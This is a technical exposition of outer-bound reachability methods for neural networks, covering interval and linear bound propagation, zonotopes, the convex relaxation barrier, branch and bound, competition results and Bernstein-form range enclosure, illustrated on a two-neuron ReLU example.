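# Outer bounds on the reachable outputs of neural networks: Bernstein polynomials and semidefinite programming

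## The reachable set and what an outer bound proves

Reachability analysis tries to prove something about every output a neural network can produce from a given set of inputs. Testing cannot do this, because even a small set of real-valued inputs contains infinitely many points and a tester can try only finitely many. Engineers want such proofs when a network steers a vehicle or classifies images that may have been tampered with, because tiny changes to an input sometimes change the output a great deal.

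Computing the exact set of a network's outputs is intractable in general, so methods usually compute a larger set of some simple shape that certainly contains it, and check safety on that. Whether the check is useful depends on how much larger this set is than the true one. Two families of methods try to keep the excess small by going beyond linear approximations. One bounds the network by polynomials in Bernstein form, a way of writing a polynomial so that its coefficients enclose its values. The other uses semidefinite programming, which minimises a linear function over symmetric matrices that have no negative eigenvalue.

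### The network and its output set

A feedforward network passes its input through a chain of layers. Layer k multiplies the values from the layer before by a weight matrix Wₖ, adds a bias vector bₖ, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to each entry. With a₀ = x as the input and m layers in all,

zₖ = Wₖaₖ₋₁ + bₖ and aₖ = max(0, zₖ) for k = 1, …, m − 1,

f(x) = Wₘaₘ₋₁ + bₘ.

The entries of zₖ are the pre-activations. The ReLU, max(0, z), leaves a positive number unchanged (the neuron is then active) and replaces a negative one with zero. Other networks use a smooth function such as tanh instead. *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (Xiang, Tran and Johnson, 2017) defines the reachable set for a set X of allowed inputs as f(X) = {f(x) : x ∈ X}. This definition applies to any activation.

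A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is small enough to work out by hand:

f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂), with both inputs in [−1, 1].

Its reachable set is exactly the interval [0, 2]. To prove this, cut the input square along its two diagonals, which are the lines where a pre-activation is zero. That leaves four triangles, and on each of them f is linear:

- On the right, where x₁ ≥ |x₂|, both neurons are active and f = 2x₁.
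- At the top, where x₂ ≥ |x₁|, only the first is active and f = x₁ + x₂.
- At the bottom, where −x₂ ≥ |x₁|, only the second is active and f = x₁ − x₂.
- On the left, where x₁ ≤ −|x₂|, neither is active and f = 0.

None of these expressions exceeds 2 on the square, and f is a sum of two non-negative terms, so every output lies in [0, 2]. Every value in that interval occurs, because the input (t, 0) gives the output 2t as t runs from 0 to 1. Each neuron also reaches 2 on its own, the first at (1, 1) and the second at (1, −1), but they never both reach 2 at the same input. A method that does not account for this will overestimate the sum, so even this small network is a fair test.

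### What containment proves

Let S be the set of acceptable outputs. The network is safe on X if f(X) lies inside S. Suppose a method returns an outer bound R, a set that contains f(X). If R lies inside S, then so does f(X), and the network is safe. If R extends outside S, we can't tell from R whether the network is safe, because the part outside S may contain no actual outputs.

Suppose the two-neuron network is safe when its output stays below 2.5. The bound [0, 2.4] proves it safe, but the looser bound [0, 3] proves nothing, even though the network is safe. If the limit were 1.5, the network would be unsafe, and [0, 3] would again prove nothing. Proving a network unsafe requires an actual input whose output exceeds the limit, such as (1, 0). *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019) describes the trade-off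 as missing no unsafe network but raising false alarms, at a rate that depends on how tight the bound is.

A method is sound if its set always contains the reachable set, and complete if it can also settle every case. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) lists three variants of one reachability method. The first computes the exact set, the second computes an approximate set that contains the exact one, and the third computes a relaxed set that contains the approximate one and takes less computation. All three variants are sound, but only the exact one is complete.

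Image classification is the standard application. The network returns one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. If it correctly puts an image x* in class c, and each pixel may change by at most ε, the allowed inputs form a box around x*, the ℓ∞ ball. Fazlyab and colleagues write the safe region as the set of score vectors y with y_c ≥ y_i for every other class i, which is a polytope. Limiting the Euclidean length of the change instead, ‖x − x*‖₂ ≤ ε, gives an ℓ2 ball. The two sets are very different for the same ε. In an image of 784 pixels, a corner of the box lies at Euclidean distance 28ε from x*, so a robustness claim means little unless it specifies the norm.

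Bounding each score by its own interval is a poor way to check robustness. Suppose one score is t + 1 and the other is t, with t anywhere between 0 and 3. The intervals [1, 4] and [0, 3] overlap, but the first score is always larger by 1. One can instead bound the difference f_c − f_i directly. This takes little extra computation because the last layer is linear, so the difference is the output of a network with a different last row.

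In feedback control, x is a measurement such as a tracking error and f(x) is the command to the machine. If a steering actuator accepts angles from −25 to 25 degrees, then S is that interval, and an outer bound of [−22, 19] proves that the actuator can accept every command the network gives for inputs in X. It doesn't prove that the vehicle stays on the road, which depends on many commands in sequence. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied 45 networks from a prototype collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLUs. Using an exact search, they proved, for instance, that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

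### Why not compute the exact set?

The method from the two-neuron example works for any ReLU network whose input set is a polytope. Once we fix which neurons are active, the network is a linear function on a polytope, and a linear program can find its largest value. But a layer of n neurons has 2ⁿ on-off patterns, so Xiang and colleagues write its exact output set as a union of up to 2ⁿ polyhedra, which is generally not convex. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) reports the same exponential worst case for image networks, with the number of pixels in the exponent, and uses a single larger set instead.

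Many patterns never occur. A network with ten inputs and one hidden layer of 100 neurons splits the input space into at most about 1.9 × 10¹³ pieces, while 1.3 × 10³⁰ patterns are conceivable. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) state that a network with d inputs and m layers of at most n neurons has on the order of n^((m−1)d) linear pieces. For the two-neuron network, this gives 2² = 4, which is correct. They also prove that going through the pieces one by one is essentially the best possible algorithm if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. This hypothesis is the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time.

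The original hardness result also uses 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses. Each clause requires at least one of three literals (variables or their negations) to be true. Katz and colleagues turn each variable into a network input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A clause with literals q₁, q₂, q₃ becomes 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃), which is 1 if any literal is true and 0 otherwise. The network adds up these values, and the total can equal the number of clauses only if the formula is satisfiable. Any method for deciding whether the network reaches that output can therefore solve 3-SAT. From this they conclude that verification is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for NP-complete problems.

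The proof had a gap because it did not restrict the real-valued inputs to 0 and 1. It added neurons to exclude the values in between, requiring max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) to stay within [0, ε]. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) points out that every x in [0, 1] meets this condition. The paper instead requires |x − ½| = ½, which two ReLUs can express and only 0 and 1 satisfy. It also supplies a missing step in the other half of the argument by showing that a satisfying input needs only a reasonable number of digits.

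The claim survives in a sharper form, since Sälzer and Lange get NP-hardness from one hidden layer and a single output. Over inputs in [0, 1] their network computes

Σᵢ |xᵢ − ½| − Σⱼ max(0, 1 − sum of the literals in clause j).

With N variables, this is at most N/2, with equality exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Finding the upper end of the output interval is therefore NP-hard, even for wider versions of the two-neuron example.

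Froese and colleagues show that it is also NP-hard to approximate a ReLU network's maximum within any multiplicative factor. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) had earlier proved a related result about the smallest change to an input, measured in the ℓ1 norm, that flips a classifier's decision. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate that change within a factor of 0.99 ln n for a network with n neurons. A fast method can therefore give sound bounds on every network, but not guarantee tight ones. These are worst-case results, and trained networks may well be easier, since Katz and colleagues found that their search could often ignore many of the ReLUs. Still, Weng and colleagues note that Reluplex can take a few hours on a single data point for a network with 300 hidden neurons.

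### Shapes for the outer bound

The table gives the common shapes for a network with d inputs and p outputs. Storage is how many numbers it takes to specify the set.

| Shape | Definition | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Box | l ≤ y ≤ u in each coordinate | 2p |
| Polytope | Hy ≤ h, with r inequalities | r(p + 1) |
| Zonotope | y = c + Gλ, with each of r entries of λ in [0, 1] | p(r + 1) |
| Ellipsoid | ‖Ay + b‖₂ ≤ 1, with A symmetric | p(p + 3)/2 |
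| Pair of polynomials | lower(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ upper(x) for all x in X, degree L in each input | 2p(L + 1)^d |

The first four are sets in the output space. Fazlyab and colleagues describe all four, as input sets, by quadratic inequalities, which their semidefinite program uses. All four are convex, while the reachable set of a ReLU network often is not. If the safe region is convex, as it is in classification, this difference alone does not prevent a proof of safety, because a convex region that contains f(X) also contains its convex hull. But if the unsafe region lies in a gap that the convex hull fills, no convex outer bound can prove safety.

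*BERN-NN* (Fatnassi and Yamamoto, 2022) aims to find two polynomials in the inputs for each network output, one that stays below the output on a given box of inputs and one that stays above it. The storage these polynomials need grows exponentially with the number of inputs, but they bound how the output depends on the input, whereas a set bounds only which outputs can occur.

The two-neuron network shows what this is worth. The four linear pieces combine into a single formula, f(x) = x₁ + max(|x₁|, |x₂|), and so

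x₁ ≤ f(x) ≤ x₁ + 1 on the whole square.

Suppose f is a controller and the next state of the machine is x₁ − f(x). Knowing only that x₁ lies in [−1, 1] and f(x) in [0, 2], we can conclude only that the next state lies in [−3, 1]. The relation gives the exact range, [−1, 0]. But for f itself, the relation gives only [−1, 2], while the true range is [0, 2]. Neither kind of bound is always tighter, so the better choice depends on how the output will be used.

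Methods other than polynomial approximation can also keep the relation between a network's input and output. Weng and colleagues bound each output between two linear functions of the input. The verification tool in *NNV* (2020) stores the machine's state and the controller's command in terms of the same underlying variables, so the computation preserves the link between them.

### Measuring looseness

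For a single output, the natural measure of a bound's tightness is interval width. A bound of [0, 3] on the two-neuron network has width 3, while the true width is 2. With several outputs, one can compare volumes, though a set with a tiny volume can still extend far in the direction that matters for safety.

Area is also easy to miscalculate. Fatnassi and Yamamoto compare enclosures of a single ReLU on [−6, 10] by the area between the upper and lower curves. The usual triangle, with corners (−6, 0), (0, 0) and (10, 10), has area 30, and the usual zonotope, a parallelogram, has area 60, but they report 80 for both. They report 37.5 for their degree-2 polynomials and 28.1 for their degree-3 ones, which would make the degree-2 enclosure looser than the triangle and the degree-3 enclosure only slightly tighter.

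In classification, we want to bound the margin, the smallest value of f_c − f_i over the allowed inputs. A positive lower bound proves robustness against class i, and of two sound methods, the one with the higher lower bound is tighter. Methods can also be compared by the largest radius ε for which they prove robustness. On small networks, Weng and colleagues certified radii within a factor of two to three of the exact values, and their method ran more than 10,000 times as fast as the exact search.

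Ideally, all of these comparisons would be with the true reachable set, but it is seldom available. Random sampling gives an inner estimate, because the output for any input in X belongs to f(X). A gradient attack usually gives a better one by following the slope of the output towards the worst input it can find. If an attack on the two-neuron network finds the output 2 and a sound method returns an upper bound of 3, the true maximum lies between 2 and 3.

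Inner estimates can also miss large outputs. About one random input in forty gives the two-neuron network an output above 1.9, and such inputs become rarer as the network has more input variables. A gradient attack started at (0.5, 0.2) reaches an output of 2, but one started at (−0.5, 0.2) stays there and returns 0, because both neurons are inactive and the gradient is zero. A wide gap between the attack's result and the outer bound may therefore come from a weak attack or a loose bound.

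Certification and attacks also bracket the robust accuracy over a whole test set. Verified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that a method proves robust to every allowed perturbation. If a network classifies 950 of 1,000 test images correctly, a method certifies 700 of those, and an attack breaks another 150, then the true robust accuracy is between 70% and 80%, and 100 images remain undecided. Verified accuracy is the hardest of these measures to interpret because it depends on the network as well as the method. A higher figure may come from a tighter bound or from a network trained to be easy to bound.

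## Interval, linear and exact methods

The cheapest outer bound comes from interval arithmetic, which replaces every number in the network by a lower and an upper limit.

### Interval arithmetic

Suppose the values entering a layer lie between the vectors l and u. A neuron's pre-activation is largest when every value with a positive weight sits at its upper limit and every value with a negative weight at its lower limit. Write W = W⁺ + W⁻, where W⁺ keeps the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones. The pre-activations then lie between

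W⁺l + W⁻u + b and W⁺u + W⁻l + b.

The ReLU is increasing, so applying it to both limits gives the interval for the neuron's output. Interval bound propagation repeats this layer by layer, and it takes little more computation than running the network a few times.

In the two-neuron example, the second neuron has weights 1 and −1, so its upper limit is 1·1 + (−1)·(−1) = 2 and its lower limit is −2. The first neuron has the same interval. After the ReLU, both outputs lie in [0, 2], and adding them gives [0, 4]. Each neuron's interval is exact, but the sum is not, because the two neurons never reach 2 at the same input. The intervals alone do not show that both neurons depend on the same x₁.

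The error in interval bounds compounds with depth. A layer with weight matrix W turns half-widths r into |W|r, so a neuron with 100 inputs and weights of ±0.1 multiplies a common half-width by 10. In the first layer the neuron's value can actually vary this much, since each input can move independently, but in later layers the interval is usually too wide because the 100 values all depend on the same network inputs and can rarely reach their worst limits together.

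Interval bounds are still useful in training. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) notes that carefully tuned training against interval bounds had reached the best verified accuracy of the time. Even crude bounds are fairly tight on networks trained this way.

### The triangle and linear bound propagation

To let shared inputs cancel, a method has to carry each neuron as a function of the inputs. The ReLU is the only obstacle. If l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0, it is linear on [l, u] and needs no approximation. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, and we can enclose the graph of a = max(0, z) in its convex hull. Since the ReLU is convex, its graph lies on or below the chord from (l, 0) to (u, u), and the hull is the triangle

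a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The upper line is also the degree-1 Bernstein polynomial of the ReLU on [l, u]. The triangle is tallest at z = 0, where its height is −lu/(u − l), so tighter limits on z give a tighter relaxation.

For both neurons of the example l = −2 and u = 2, so a ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding the two lines gives

f ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The x₂ terms cancel, and the bound drops from 4 to 3. Triangles alone can't lower it further, because at the input (1, 0) they allow both neurons to output 1.5, although the true value is 1 for each.

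A linear program can optimise over all the triangles of a network, but it is slow when there are many neurons. CROWN uses no solver and bounds each ReLU with one line above and one below. The lower line is αz, which is valid for any slope α between 0 and 1 because it lies at or below z when z is positive and at or below 0 when z is negative. A backward pass then gives a lower bound on the output.

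1. Write the output as a linear function of the last hidden layer's values.
2. Replace each value by its lower line if its coefficient is positive and by its upper line if the coefficient is negative. The result is linear in the pre-activations.
3. Substitute z = Wa + b, which gives a linear function of the layer before.
4. Continue to the input. Over a box with centre c and half-widths r, the minimum of gᵀx + h is gᵀc − Σ|gᵢ|rᵢ + h.

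The same method gives upper bounds when the lines are swapped. Each neuron's l and u must be known before the pass starts. They are computed layer by layer, by running the same procedure with that neuron as the output.

The methods in this family differ mainly in the lower slope. Fast-Lin, the method of Weng and colleagues, sets α = u/(u − l), which makes the lower line parallel to the upper one. CROWN uses the slope that minimizes the area between the lower line and the ReLU. That area is (αl² + (1 − α)u²)/2, which is linear in α, so CROWN sets α = 1 when u exceeds −l and α = 0 otherwise. But the smallest area need not give the best final bound. α-CROWN therefore adjusts all the slopes by gradient ascent on the final bound. Every α in [0, 1] is valid, so the bound is sound even if the ascent stops early.

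The lower end of the two-neuron example shows the difference. With slopes α₁ and α₂,

f ≥ α₁(x₁ + x₂) + α₂(x₁ − x₂),

and the minimum over the square is −2·max(α₁, α₂). Fast-Lin's slope of ½ gives −1. CROWN's area rule is tied here, and an unlucky choice of 1 would give −2. Gradient ascent moves both slopes to 0 and recovers the exact lower end, so α-CROWN's interval is [0, 3].

### Zonotopes

A linear layer maps a zonotope c + Gλ, with the entries of λ in [0, 1], exactly: c becomes Wc + b and G becomes WG. For an unstable ReLU, the usual construction encloses the graph in a parallelogram between two parallel lines of slope s = u/(u − l) and adds one new entry μ to λ:

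a = sz − slμ, with μ in [0, 1].

In the example, each neuron becomes z/2 + μ, and the sum is x₁ + μ₁ + μ₂, with range [−1, 3]. Fast-Lin gives the same range because, as Salman and colleagues show, both methods use the same pair of parallel lines. The upper end is tighter than with interval arithmetic and the lower end is looser, so intersecting the two ranges gives a tighter bound than either alone.

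A constrained zonotope adds linear equations Aλ = d, which can cut the parallelogram down to the triangle and restore the lower bound of 0 in the example. Finding the largest value of a coordinate then requires a linear program, whereas an ordinary zonotope requires only a sum. The star sets in NNV are closely related but use linear inequalities on λ instead of equations.

### The convex barrier

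No choice of lines within the triangles gives a bound below 3 on the two-neuron example. Salman and colleagues prove a general version of this. They consider all methods that enclose each activation in a convex region over its interval [l, u] and then bound the output over those regions. The tightest such region is the convex hull, so for ReLU networks the triangle linear program is the best of these methods. They also prove that, for ReLU and most common activations, taking the Lagrangian dual of the original non-convex problem gives the same optimum as the relaxed problem. This dual replaces constraints with penalties and looks for the penalties that give the best bound. Fast-Lin, CROWN, zonotopes and the dual methods therefore cannot give a tighter bound than this optimum, a limit called the convex relaxation barrier.

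To measure how much this limit matters, they solved the triangle program exactly, including two linear programs per neuron for the tightest l and u. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years. On ten MNIST images (handwritten digits), for networks trained normally or on adversarial examples, a gradient attack needed a perturbation 1.5 to 5 times as large as the largest one certified. The ratio stayed below 1.5 for networks trained against the relaxation. On ten CIFAR-10 images (small colour photographs), it was between 1.5 and 2 for all networks.

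The attack may have missed smaller perturbations, so these ratios may overstate the looseness. A second experiment avoids this problem by including an exact search with a time limit of one hour. The table gives bounds on the robust error of a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Robust error is the share of test images that the network gets wrong under at least one allowed perturbation.

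| Training | ε | Attack, lower bound | Exact search, lower and upper | Triangle program, upper | Backward pass, upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.03 | 20.4% | 20.4% and 48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 15.9% | 16.3% and 34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| Against the relaxation | 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% and 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

In the middle row, exact search proves at least 65.6% of the images robust, and the best possible triangle bound proves 38.4%. The relaxation therefore accounts for at least 27 percentage points of the gap. Solving the program exactly instead of by a backward pass recovers only 10 points. In the last row, the relaxation accounts for less than 3 points, so the barrier's effect depends heavily on how the network was trained.

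In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trace the loss to the intervals. They show that α-CROWN's lines are already the best possible lines over a box of pre-activations, but the box contains combinations that never occur. In the two-neuron example, the lines must hold on the whole square [−2, 2]², including the corner (2, 2), where the two ReLUs add up to 4. The pairs (z₁, z₂) that occur form the diamond |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2, which has half the area and where the ReLUs add up to at most 2.

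*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) passes the barrier while still relaxing one neuron at a time. It bounds each neuron in terms of its separate inputs, not only their weighted sum. In the example, x₁ ≤ 1 implies max(0, x₁ + x₂) ≤ 1 + x₂ for the first neuron and max(0, x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂ for the second. Adding these gives f ≤ 2, which is exact. A neuron with many inputs has exponentially many such inequalities, so a solver has to add them selectively. A fast propagation algorithm built on this idea outperformed the strongest possible algorithm limited by the barrier on a standard set of test networks.

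### Branching to an exact answer

A mixed-integer program describes an unstable ReLU exactly, using a variable δ that is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is inactive:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ uδ, a ≤ z − l(1 − δ), with δ in {0, 1}.

Setting δ = 1 forces a = z, and setting δ = 0 forces a = 0. If δ may take any value between 0 and 1, eliminating it from the last two inequalities recovers the triangle's upper line. The relaxed and exact problems therefore differ only in whether the δ's must be integers.

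Branch and bound settles the δ's one at a time. It computes a bound, and if the bound is too weak it splits the problem in two, with some neuron active in one half and inactive in the other. Take the two-neuron example with the requirement that the output stay below 2.5:

- Without a split the bound is 3, which proves nothing.
- With the first neuron inactive, f is the second neuron's output alone, and the bound is 2. This half is finished.
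- With the first neuron active, f ≤ (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1, which is 3 at (1, 1). The overall bound is still 3.
- Splitting the second neuron in this half leaves f = 2x₁ or f = x₁ + x₂, and each is at most 2.

The first split alone does not improve the bound, but the second makes it exact. This takes three finished pieces, whereas listing every combination would take four. In a large network, most of the reduction comes from pieces that finish early, but the worst case is still 2ⁿ pieces for n unstable neurons.

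A verifier can also split the inputs. Cutting the square at x₂ = 0 shrinks the neurons' intervals to [−1, 2] and [−2, 1] on the upper half, and the triangle bound falls to 8/3 on both halves, whereas splitting a single neuron does not improve the bound here. However, the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so verifiers use input splitting only for networks with few inputs.

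A split adds a constraint such as z ≤ 0, which the standard backward pass has no direct way to use. β-CROWN adds it to the pass with a multiplier β ≥ 0. Suppose we need the largest x₁ on the piece where both neurons are inactive. The true answer is 0, but a backward pass over the whole square returns 1. On this piece −z₁ and −z₂ are non-negative, so adding β(−z₁ − z₂) = −2βx₁ to x₁ cannot decrease it. Hence x₁ ≤ (1 − 2β)x₁ on this piece for every β ≥ 0, and β = ½ gives the exact bound of 0. Gradient steps can improve the multipliers, as they do the slopes in α-CROWN, and a GPU can process many pieces at once.

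Cutting planes are extra inequalities that every true solution satisfies but some relaxed solutions violate. GCP-CROWN gives each cut its own multiplier in the backward pass, so bound propagation can use general cuts without calling a linear programming solver for every bound. BICCOS derives cuts from the branching. In the example, the piece with the first neuron inactive is safe, so any violation must have δ₁ = 1 and, by symmetry, δ₂ = 1. Imposing both gives f = 2x₁ ≤ 2, which completes the proof. A cut found in one part of the search can thus close pieces elsewhere.

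### Which methods lead

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) compare 13 tools on common hardware budgets. The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The best tool on a benchmark gets 100 points, so the maximum is 2,400. α,β-CROWN, which combines the CROWN methods with cuts and branch and bound, won with 2,344. Vibecheck, which its developers built over two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 2,279. It combines linear bounds, zonotopes, integer programming and branching. PyRAT, which relies on zonotopes, was third with 1,814. Ladner and colleagues conclude that linear bound propagation on GPUs with branch and bound performs best, as in the year before. None of the tool descriptions mentions semidefinite programming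 or Bernstein polynomials.

Another entrant, SuperSimple, runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops without branching, so comparing it with tools that branch shows how much branching contributes. The table lists the number of properties each tool proved.

| Benchmark | Parameters | SuperSimple | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 54 | 139 |
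| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 4,000 | 161 | 418 |
| MalBeWare (malware classification) | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 120 | 121 |
| CIFAR-100 (image classification) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 0 | 127 |

SuperSimple ran on a CPU and α,β-CROWN on a GPU, so branching does not account for all of the difference. The CIFAR-100 row also puts SuperSimple at a disadvantage, because the proposers had removed the images that plain CROWN can verify. On MalBeWare, however, branching is almost unnecessary.

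When Katz and colleagues studied the small ACAS Xu networks in 2017, some properties took days to check and some runs never finished. Three tools now settle all 186 ACAS Xu instances within 116 seconds per instance. Four tools also solved all 100 instances of a benchmark that encodes random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables as ReLU networks, so instances of a provably hard problem are not always hard at this size.

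The largest network in the competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Parameter count is a poor predictor of difficulty, since a large network is easy to verify when few of its neurons are unstable. For one benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on six much smaller convolutional networks trained to be easy to certify, with 10,000 test images each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and 2,994 of the 60,000 runs timed out. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, a wide network has a verified accuracy of 60.3% with 14.3% of the runs undecided, and a narrower one has 66.0% with 6.6% undecided. The wide network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6%, so it may well be the more robust of the two.

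The competition also counts a claimed proof as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, although a sound method can have an unsound implementation. ACT, which finished tenth, received credit for all 200 properties of the vision transformer benchmark, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, so its transformer result needs independent confirmation. α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer, and NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, gave 94.

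### Keeping the shape of the pre-activation set

Chiu and colleagues' affine-image method tightens the bounds before any branching. It keeps the set {Wx + b : x in the previous layer's ellipsoid} alongside the usual intervals. In the two-neuron example, the corresponding image of the input square is exactly the diamond. Finding good linear bounds over such a set leads to a semidefinite constraint on a large dense matrix. Chiu and colleagues replace this constraint with the simpler requirement that each diagonal entry be at least a weighted sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Any matrix that meets this requirement has no negative eigenvalues, so the bound is still sound, but somewhat looser.

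They tested the method on ℓ2 balls, where linear bounds are weak because a box around the ball can reach √n times as far from the centre as the ball does. The table gives verified accuracy, with average seconds per image in brackets, for five convolutional networks trained without special regularisation. SDP-CROWN is the method's predecessor, from Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025). The attack column shows the highest accuracy that any verifier could prove.

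| Network and radius | Attack | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | BICCOS | SDP-CROWN | Affine image | Affine image with branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal training, 0.15 | 98% | 3% (2) | 29.5% (109) | 30.5% (112) | 42% (8) | 69% (10) | 86.5% (27) |
| MNIST, adversarial training, 0.25 | 98.5% | 0% (2) | 2.5% (147) | 3.5% (147) | 33% (8) | 90.5% (4) | 96.5% (7) |
| CIFAR-10, normal training, 8/255 | 75.5% | 5% (2) | 24% (105) | 25% (104) | 34.5% (7) | 51.5% (21) | 61.5% (40) |
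| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv, 32/255 | 63.5% | 0.5% (3) | 12.5% (122) | 13.5% (123) | 9% (8) | 39.5% (25) | 49% (49) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv4, 32/255 | 53% | 0.5% (3) | 12.5% (118) | 13.5% (116) | 14.5% (7) | 37.5% (21) | 42% (43) |

On the first network, branching raises α-CROWN's result from 3% to 29.5% but takes more than 40 times as long, and the cuts in BICCOS add one point. A better initial bound improves the result more than either, in a tenth of β-CROWN's running time. Branching and cuts help less as the radius grows, because more neurons become unstable and each triangle gets larger. These figures cover only ℓ2 balls, so they don't show that the affine-image method would beat α,β-CROWN on boxes, which make up most of the competition.

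## The Bernstein form of a polynomial and the range bounds it gives

A polynomial can follow a curved function more closely than a straight line can, but its largest value over a box is hard to find. The coefficients of its Bernstein form are enough to bound that value. Sergei Bernstein introduced the underlying basis in 1912 for a short proof that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on an interval. Garloff and Smith, in their *Preface* to a 2012 journal issue on the subject, trace the range bounds to a 1966 paper by Cargo and Shisha.

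### The basis and the enclosure

On an interval [l, u], the Bernstein polynomials of degree L are

Bᵢ(x) = C(L, i) (x − l)ⁱ (u − x)^(L−i) / (u − l)^L for i = 0, …, L,

where C(L, i) is a binomial coefficient. Every polynomial p of degree at most L equals Σ bᵢBᵢ(x) for exactly one choice of numbers bᵢ, its Bernstein coefficients. To find them, substitute x = l + (u − l)t, so that t runs from 0 to 1, and expand p as Σ aⱼtʲ. Then

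bᵢ = Σ aⱼ C(i, j)/C(L, j), summed over j from 0 to i.

For x² on [−1, 1], the substitution x = 2t − 1 gives 1 − 4t + 4t². The degree-2 Bernstein coefficients are therefore b₀ = 1, b₁ = 1 − 4/2 = −1 and b₂ = 1 − 4 + 4 = 1.

None of the Bᵢ is negative on [l, u], because x − l and u − x are both non-negative there. By the binomial theorem, they add up to ((x − l) + (u − x))^L / (u − l)^L = 1. So p(x) is a weighted average of the coefficients, with weights Bᵢ(x), and a weighted average lies between the smallest and the largest of its terms:

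min bᵢ ≤ p(x) ≤ max bᵢ for every x in [l, u].

This property is range enclosure. For x² it gives [−1, 1], while the true range is [0, 1].

On a box, each basis function is a product of one-variable Bernstein polynomials, one per variable, and the coefficients form an array with one index per variable. The products are again non-negative and add up to 1, so the same proof works.

The coefficients also bound the graph of the polynomial. Dang and Testylier (2012), in *Reachability Analysis for Polynomial Dynamical Systems Using the Bernstein Expansion*, plot each bᵢ at the grid point l + (u − l)i/L and use the fact that the graph lies in the convex hull of these points. For x² the points are (−1, 1), (0, −1) and (1, 1), so x² ≥ 2|x| − 1. This bound is tighter than the constant bound of −1 everywhere except at 0.

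### Exact coefficients and sampled values

Bernstein's own construction starts from any continuous function g and uses its values at the grid points as coefficients, bᵢ = g(l + (u − l)i/L). The resulting polynomial approaches g as L grows, but it usually differs from g even when g is a polynomial of degree at most L. In one variable, the construction reproduces only linear functions. For example, with L = 2 on [−1, 1], the samples of x² are 1, 0 and 1, and the polynomial with these coefficients is (1 + x²)/2.

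A method that treats samples of a polynomial as its exact Bernstein coefficients can be unsound. For x² on [−1, 1] at degree 3, the samples are 1, 1/9, 1/9 and 1, and the interval [1/9, 1] misses the value 0. The exact coefficients are 1, −1/3, −1/3 and 1, which enclose the range. Samples give only an inner estimate of the function's range, although they do enclose the range of the approximating polynomial because they are its exact coefficients.

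*BERN-NN* (Fatnassi, Khedr and colleagues) defines Bernstein coefficients by sampling the function. It then states, in the same notation, that the smallest and largest coefficients bound the range of any polynomial, which is false for coefficients defined this way. *BERN-NN-IBF* (Fatnassi, Feeney and colleagues) repeats the sampling definition, but its worked example uses exact coefficients. For x³ on [1, 2] it lists 1, 2, 4 and 8, where sampling would give 1, 2.37, 4.63 and 8. Bounding a ReLU network with polynomials requires sampling to replace the ReLU with a polynomial, and exact rewriting in Bernstein form to bound the result.

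### When the bound is exact

The first and last coefficients equal p(l) and p(u). On a box, the coefficients at the corners of the array equal the values of p at the corners of the box. If the smallest coefficient is at a corner, the lower bound is exact because p takes that value.

The converse also holds. Suppose p(x) equals the smallest coefficient at some x in the box. Since p(x) is a weighted average of the coefficients, every coefficient with positive weight must have that value. Inside the box, all the weights are positive, so all the coefficients are equal. On a face of the box, the coefficients with positive weight include a corner coefficient. In both cases, some corner coefficient equals the minimum. Garloff (1993), in *The Bernstein Algorithm*, calls this the vertex condition. We need only the position of the smallest coefficient to check it, so we can tell whether a bound is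 exact without knowing the true range.

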